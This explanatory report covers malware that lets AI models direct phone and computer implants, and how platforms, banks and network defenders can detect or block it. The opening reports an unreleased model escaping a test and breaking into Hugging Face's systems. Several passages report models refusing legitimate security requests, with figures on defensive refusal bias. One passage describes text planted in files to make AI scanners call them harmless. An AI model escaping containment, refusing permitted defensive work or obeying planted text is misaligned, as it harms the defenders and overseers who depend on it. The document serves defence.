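Its main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual cloud model, but the model refused the request. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which delayed its response. Few companies have the expertise to make that switch during an emergency.

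Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 examples from a national cyber defence competition for American college students. *Defensive Refusal Bias*, their paper, reports that models refused defenders' requests containing security-related keywords 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. Models most often refused requests for help with making systems more secure (43.8%) and analysing malware (34.3%).

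These findings are a strong argument against relying on keywords. Defenders need words such as "malware" and "exploit" to describe their work, but PromptSpy can operate without them. Making a model refuse more requests in response to PromptSpy could therefore hinder the people analysing it and have little effect on the malware.

Attackers also face some of this penalty, although Cisco Talos says they face none. Gemini refused some requests from both UNC795 and the operator of the dental clinic botnet. But attackers can often switch to another model, while an investigator whose employer has approved only one may not be able to.

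Cisco Talos recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse and have an alternative ready. They could run an open-weight model themselves, rent a server for one, or automatically send refused requests to a second model. Talos also suggests that companies in the same industry could share a model. Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* argues that organisations should set their own safeguards and be able to lift some temporarily under authorised conditions.

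A provider could instead relax its safeguards for security teams whose identity it has checked. Their work would stay on a service where the provider can still detect misuse, but attackers would have more reason to steal those accounts.

### Models that no provider can switch off

A provider can close an attacker's account, but the attacker can still run an open-weight model elsewhere because nobody can recall downloaded copies. For example, if Hugging Face revokes PROMPTSTEAL's keys, the attackers can run the same model with the same prompts on their own server.

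Cisco Talos says that state-backed attackers moved to models on their own servers after providers banned them, although it names no groups. Many other attackers appear not to have moved. In the logs that Talos analysed, attackers were still using commercial programming agents successfully. Commercial services are convenient, and attackers who are not losing their accounts have little reason to switch.

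Cost may not keep attackers on model APIs. In the earlier example, a 20-step task cost $0.12 through an API. If a suitable private server costs $2 an hour, or $48 a day, it is cheaper than the API for more than 400 tasks a day. An attacker with fewer victims would pay more per task for the server but might accept that to avoid bans. A private server always costs more for attackers who use stolen keys, because they pay nothing for the API.

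Quality is also becoming less of an obstacle, as Qwen-UI-Agent's benchmark results suggest, although a model of that size still needs a server.

Defenders can block that server or ask the hosting company to shut it down, as they do with ordinary C2 servers. But the model provider no longer receives the requests, so it can't warn anyone about the malware or help count the victims.

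## What phone platforms and network defenders can do

Whichever model directs an implant, the implant must be installed on the device, get permission to control it, and carry out every action there. Phone makers, banks and network administrators can interfere at each of these points. Their defences also work against scripted malware, and still work if the attacker moves to a private model that no provider can switch off.

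The table follows an infection on an Android phone from the first link to the investigation afterwards.

| Step | What the attacker needs | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Download | A victim who follows a link | Warnings about scam messages and dangerous websites |
| Installation | A phone that accepts the app | Play Protect, developer verification, Advanced Protection |
| Permission | Accessibility access | Restricted settings, Google Play's rules, Advanced Protection |
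| Control | A connection to a model or a C2 server | Network filters, monitoring of programs |
| Theft | A bank that accepts the payment | Checks for remote control, confirmation on another device |
| Investigation | No record of what happened | Intrusion Logging |

### Installing the app

PromptSpy and RatHat both reach phones through sideloading (installing an app from outside an app store). Play Protect, Android's built-in malware scanner, checks sideloaded apps as well as those from Google Play. According to Google's help page *Improve device security with Advanced Protection for Android*, it is on by default and looks for harmful behaviour, but the page gives no detection rate. RatHat's regular rebuilds are meant to make it harder for scanners to recognise.

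Google is now adding developer verification, in which developers prove their identity to Google and register their apps. Unregistered apps can't be installed the normal way on certified Android devices, which come with Google's services and Play Protect. The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026) cites an estimate from F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, that certified devices make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China.

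Android's new developer verification check doesn't yet cover the kind of download that RatHat's operators use. Since 30 September 2026 it has applied only in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and only to seven app stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, reports that Google will extend it to every country from January 2027, starting with the same seven stores and then adding sideloaded apps over several months.

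Once attackers have to register their identities with Google, they will find it harder to start again after being caught. PromptSpy and a related malicious app, for example, carried the same developer certificate, so Google could have blocked both by blocking one developer. A criminal may still manage to register under a false or stolen identity, but would need a new one after each ban.

Google says registered apps already account for over 99% of Android installations. This suggests that the change will disrupt few users, but the figure is little help in estimating how much malware the change will stop. Malware is a tiny share of all installations, so most of it could be in unregistered apps.

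Experienced users will still be able to install unregistered apps. According to Google's *Understanding Android developer verification*, they can either use ADB, which is exempt, or complete the "advanced flow", a one-time setup in which they accept the risks. Android Authority's *Google begins rolling out Android’s controversial new sideloading flow* (2026) adds that the setup includes a restart and a 24-hour wait. The restart and the wait are well suited to stopping phone scams, because a caller who pretends to be from the bank needs to keep the victim talking. The restart ends the call, and the wait gives the victim a day to ask someone else. The setup only began to reach phones in August 2026, so it is too early to know how many scams it prevents.

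Much of the burden falls on independent developers. Keep Android Open, a campaign against the change, objects that they will have to register with Google, sign its contract, pay a fee and hand over government identification. It also says there will be no way to opt out, but the advanced flow and ADB are both ways to do so. The advanced flow makes people wait a day, though, and many would probably give up on the app.

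Google has made some concessions to students and hobbyists. According to Pogorelec, they can skip the fee and the identity check if they share their apps with no more than 50 devices, up from an original limit of 20. An attacker would need 20 such accounts to reach 1,000 phones. But a volunteer whose free app has 51 users would also exceed the limit, and a developer who has to stay anonymous for safety has no good option.

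### Getting accessibility access

The next obstacle for malware is getting accessibility access, which phones have blocked by default for sideloaded apps since Android 13. Bayton's *Android 13 & up restricts permissions when apps are sideloaded* lists reading notifications and displaying over other apps as permissions that Android may restrict in the same way. Banking malware uses these to steal one-time codes and show fake login screens.

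Users can lift the restriction for an app, so it is more of a warning than a ban. Google recommends that they do this only if they trust the developer, but acknowledges that some legitimate apps, including apps for people with disabilities, need the restriction lifted. Users who sideload these apps see the same alarming message as for a banking trojan.

Other independent apps have the same problem. The *Restricted settings* page in the documentation for Lawnchair, an alternative Android home screen, explains how to lift the restriction for copies downloaded from GitHub. People who get used to following these steps may be more willing to follow similar instructions from a criminal.

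Poireault reports that RatHat's installer evades restricted settings and some of the protections around the accessibility service.

Apps on Google Play have to meet separate rules. Esper, which sells software for managing Android devices, described them around the release of Android 13. Unless an app was designed for disabled users, its developer had to justify to Google why it needed accessibility access, for example to fill in passwords, and get approval. The developer also had to explain this use prominently in the app and get the user's agreement. Android had also begun to remind users occasionally which accessibility services they had left on. The reminders might help someone tricked into enabling a fake "System Update", as FvncBot's victims were, though they could annoy people who rely on these services every day.

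### Advanced Protection

Advanced Protection is a single switch that turns on Android's strictest security settings. With it on, nobody can disable Play Protect, and only verified accessibility tools can use the accessibility service. The phone blocks new apps from unknown sources and updates to apps already sideloaded, and it warns about links from unknown senders.

The limit on accessibility access is probably the most useful of these measures against model-directed malware on phones. Without that access, an implant cannot send the model an interface tree or perform the taps the model returns, however capable the model is.

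It may also be the most disruptive for users. Password managers, automation apps and phone assistants such as Coati could lose the access they need. A disabled person's preferred tool could lose access too, if it comes from a small developer and Google has not verified the tool.

Because Advanced Protection is optional, its overall effect depends on how many people use it. If 2% of phone owners turned it on and it stopped 99% of the infections they would have had, it would prevent about 2% of all infections, assuming those owners are typical. A default setting that stopped only 30% of infections on every phone would prevent about 15 times as many. The benefit of Advanced Protection may be even smaller, because the people who turn it on are probably careful about what they install.

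### Intrusion Logging

Advanced Protection also offers Intrusion Logging, which records the phone's activity for investigators. Google's *Log your Android device activity with Advanced Protection* explains that the log includes when apps start, when the user installs or removes them, and which network addresses the phone contacts. It also includes file transfers over USB and when the phone locks and unlocks. The phone encrypts the log and stores it on Google's servers for 12 months. Google can't read it, and neither Google nor the owner can delete it early.

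The log could help investigate malware that removes itself after a theft. Suppose someone discovers in June that money left their account in May. The log might show that an unfamiliar app arrived on 3 May, that the phone looked up a model provider's address a few minutes later, and that the app disappeared the next day. It would not contain the messages between the malware and the model. TechRadar's *Google unveils new Android security tool looking to help spot spyware attacks* reports that the log also covers ADB use, which would be particularly helpful in a RatHat case.

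Intrusion Logging doesn't block anything, and the owner has to turn it on before the attack. It also creates privacy risks. The log includes the addresses of sites visited in Chrome's Incognito mode, and Google warns that the law in some places may force owners to hand over the decrypted data.

Amnesty International's *Android Intrusion Logging as a new source of data* (2026) calls Intrusion Logging the first feature from a major device maker intended specifically for this kind of forensic work. Amnesty International helped Google design it, so its assessment is not neutral. Amnesty's interest is in sophisticated attacks, and someone who suspects a government of spying on them has much more reason to turn on logging than a typical victim of banking fraud. TechRadar reported that the feature was limited to Pixel devices with Android 16 or later when it launched in May 2026, although Android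 Authority had earlier reported that it had appeared on a OnePlus tablet.

### Why iPhones are different

PromptSpy, RatHat, ArcticRAT and SurxRAT all target Android. On an iPhone, an ordinary app can't read another app's screen or press its buttons. Apple builds its screen reader, VoiceOver, and its other control features into iOS, and gives outside developers no equivalent of Android's accessibility service. If the owner agrees, an app can broadcast the screen, and those images could be sent to a model, but the app couldn't perform the taps in the model's response.

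An attacker would need a security flaw that breaks the separation between apps to run a decision loop across them. Such flaws are expensive, and attackers mostly save them for spying on selected people. An attacker with that access can often copy the data directly, without operating the apps. Apple also restricts where apps come from. Even in the European Union, where the law requires Apple to allow other app stores, it checks apps before people can install them.

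Much of the remaining risk comes from deception. Criminals can send iPhone owners to fake login pages and use a model to sort whatever they steal. A scammer could also ask to control a victim's screen during a FaceTime call, a feature available since iOS 18.

Apple's approach also disadvantages disabled users. A blind person who finds VoiceOver unsuitable can't install a different screen reader for the whole phone. Coati could not run on an iPhone the way it does on Android.

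### What a banking app can check

A bank can look for signs of remote control without knowing whether a person, a script or a model is operating the phone. On Android, its app can check which accessibility services are on, ignore taps while another app covers its window and block screenshots. Since Android 14, an app can also hide chosen parts of its screen from any service that does not declare itself an accessibility tool. If a bank hid its transfer button this way, the interface tree that malware like PromptSpy sends to its model would not include the button or its coordinates.

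Google's Play Integrity, which confirms that an app is genuine, can also warn a bank that another app may be capturing the screen or controlling the phone.

Banks have to be careful with these signals, because an app that refused to open whenever an accessibility service was running would lock out a blind customer who keeps one on all day. Play Integrity's warnings leave out accessibility services that Google has reviewed, which reduces the problem. A bank could also let everyone check their balance but require extra confirmation before a payment to someone new.

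Taps and timing can also suggest that a model is operating the app. A model working from the interface tree tends to tap the exact middle of a button, as at (540, 930) in the earlier dark mode example, while a person's taps land all over it. A model also takes time to answer, about 13 seconds per step for Coati, and a long series of similar pauses might look odd. But some customers are slow too, and a screen reader can press a button without touching any particular point, so these clues are better grounds for a closer look than for refusing a payment.

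### Confirming payments on another device

If malware controls a phone, a bank can't trust what the phone displays or what its owner appears to approve. Codes sent by text message and approval buttons in the banking app give little protection, because the malware can read the codes and press the buttons.

A separate card reader lets a bank customer catch a payment that malware on the phone has changed. Suppose a customer wants to send €50 to a friend and the malware changes this to €5,000 for a criminal. The customer scans a code from the phone with the reader, which shows the payment as the bank received it. The customer sees €5,000 and an unfamiliar account number, and stops. The reader also calculates its approval code from the amount and the account, so a code for the €50 payment would not work for the €5,000 one.

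If a bank has customers approve payments by pressing a button on a separate reader, malware on the phone can't press it, however good its model is, because the reader isn't connected to the phone. This protection fails if the customer doesn't check the account on the reader's display, or if a scammer has convinced them that the unfamiliar account is a "safe account" at their own bank. Readers also cost money, people lose them, and blind customers need a version that speaks. A bank could limit these problems by requiring a reader only for large payments or new recipients.

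If there is no reader, the bank can call the customer on a different phone or delay the first payment to a new account. Banks have little reason to publish how many fraudulent payments each check stops, since the figures would help criminals choose targets.

### Model traffic from unexpected programs

Companies can monitor their computers more closely than most people monitor their phones. Endpoint detection software runs on each computer and records which program opens a connection and which files it reads, so it can distinguish a browser connecting to Gemini from a program disguised as a printer driver doing the same. On a network filter, the two connections look much the same, because encryption hides the contents and usually leaves only the address visible.

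CLOSEDQUORUM has no C2 server for defenders to block, as Markovic points out in *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026), but defenders can look for its requests to several AI models. Few ordinary programs contact DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini one after another, so an unfamiliar program that does so deserves attention.

A company can also send all its approved AI traffic through one internal server, known as a gateway. Approved programs then don't need to contact model providers directly, so the company can block direct connections without interrupting approved work. Employees have to give up tools that can't use the gateway, and the company has to keep its list of model providers up to date. Website ratings can help with the list. Cisco Talos' *New Generative AI category added to Talos reputation services* describes a category for sites whose main purpose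 is to generate text, images, audio or video.

Some malware would not break the rule. QUIETVAULT uses the victim's own AI tool, so both the program and the address it contacts are normal. An implant that gets its model's decisions through a C2 server never contacts a model provider.

### A false-alarm example

Alerts about traffic to AI model services are of limited use because much legitimate software, including programming tools, writing aids and meeting recorders, now calls the same services.

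In a hypothetical company with 10,000 computers, five have malware that contacts a model API, and 20% of the clean computers have a legitimate program, other than a browser, that does the same. The table shows the results of three increasingly strict rules, assuming the two stricter ones wrongly flag 1% and 0.05% of the clean computers.

| When the software raises an alarm | Infected computers caught | Clean computers flagged | Correct alarms |
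|---|---|---|---|
| A program other than a browser contacts a model API | 5 | 1,999 | 0.25% |
| The program is also rare within the company | 4 | 100 | 3.8% |
| The rare program has also opened stored passwords | 3 | 5 | 38% |

If each alarm takes 15 minutes to check, the broadest rule creates about 500 hours of work and the strictest creates two hours, but the strictest rule misses two infections. The company could raise alarms only under the strictest rule and log the other connections, to search if something else reveals an attack.

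Real infections may be rarer than this. If only one computer were infected, the strictest rule would still flag five clean ones, so at most one alarm in six would be correct.

Most of the improvement comes from ordinary signs of malware, such as an unfamiliar program reading passwords. A rule based on those signs alone would also catch scripted malware that steals passwords, although it would probably raise more false alarms than a rule that also requires model traffic.

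### Searching files with CAIRN

Defenders can also search for malware before it reaches them. CAIRN, the toolkit that Cisco Talos released in September 2026, looks for traces of AI in the metadata that services such as VirusTotal have already collected about a file. This metadata includes readable text, antivirus labels and what the file did on a test computer. The analyst doesn't have to download or run the malware.

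*Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes up to 24 filters that select files for a closer look. One searches for the addresses of model providers. Another looks for software that runs a model on the victim's computer. A third finds text addressed to AI tools that analyse malware, which attackers include so that those tools will classify a file as harmless.

CAIRN then sorts what it finds into three tiers. Files in the lowest tier contain something related to AI, such as OpenAI's address, as any chatbot app could. The middle tier is for combinations that suggest an attack, such as AI traces alongside signs of a known C2 method. The highest tier is for files that match the confirmed pattern of a named malware family.

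This sorting is necessary because a broad search returns far too many files. Arctic Wolf, a security company, found more than 22,000 files that matched its AI-related rules between February 2025 and February 2026. Its rules covered both code that a model had apparently written and programs that call a model while running. Fetterman had found only about 20 more examples of AI-enabled malware with CAIRN. The two searches used different definitions, so we can't calculate an error rate from these numbers, but they show that a match alone is weak evidence of AI-enabled malware.

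CAIRN can also connect files that share a web address, AI provider or uploader. According to Markovic, Talos traced one piece of text meant to mislead AI scanners to an instructor who teaches simulated attacks. The same text appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in a real attack. If attackers copy from each other like this, a search rule written for one sample can also find malware by someone else.

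### Measured detection

Unit 42's data gives the best available figures for endpoint defences. As described earlier, its parent company's products raised alarms for all 12 AI-related samples that reached customers' computers. But 12 is a small number. If the products really caught only 78% of such malware, they would still have about a one in 20 chance of catching all 12:

0.78^12 ≈ 0.05

Seven of the samples were versions of FunkSec, so they were not really separate tests. If we count each of the five malware families once, the same reasoning allows a detection rate as low as 55%:

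0.55^5 ≈ 0.05

A bigger problem is that Unit 42 built its sample starting with files from its own malware reports, VirusTotal and published research. This left out malware that nobody had noticed, so the data can't show how much malware the products missed.

The fake recipe app shows how these products work. It had a valid digital signature, so it looked legitimate at first. The security software then detected that programs from that signer were uncommon in the organisation and that the file's contents looked almost random, which is usually a sign of compression or encryption. A test on an isolated machine confirmed that the app was malicious. Unit 42 reports that the app never ran successfully on a protected computer.

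These checks don't depend on whether the malware uses AI, so they should also work on an implant like CLOSEDQUORUM, although nobody has measured how often they detect it. For phones, Google's help pages on Advanced Protection and Intrusion Logging describe the features but include no figures on how many attacks they stop or uncover.

### Televisions and routers

Few people install security software on a television, router or camera, and on many of these devices they can't. Attackers already take advantage of this. One operator whose logs Cisco Talos studied apparently controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs. Televisions certified by Google have Play Protect, but many cheap TV boxes run uncertified versions of Android, so neither Play Protect nor developer verification covers them. Some of these boxes have come with malware already installed.

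Routers have no apps to tap, but an attacker can control many of them with text commands, which models write easily. The program on the router could be very small, since it would only need to pass text to a model API and run the commands that come back. No attack like this is known so far, as PromptSpy, RatHat and CLOSEDQUORUM all run on phones or computers.

Simple devices have predictable traffic, which gives defenders one advantage. A security camera may need to contact only its maker's servers and a service that sets its clock. A company can allow those addresses and block all others, which would be unworkable on a laptop. In the invented company above, about 100 of every 500 laptops would have a legitimate program that calls a model API. If none of its 500 cameras had a reason to call one, a single call from a camera would be worth investigating. Televisions are harder to judge because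 many now include an AI assistant.

Most people won't write rules like this for their homes, but they can put these devices on the guest network that many routers offer, which usually stops an infected television from reaching their phones and computers. They can also change default passwords, turn off remote management and install updates. If a router no longer gets updates from its manufacturer, the safest choice is to replace it.
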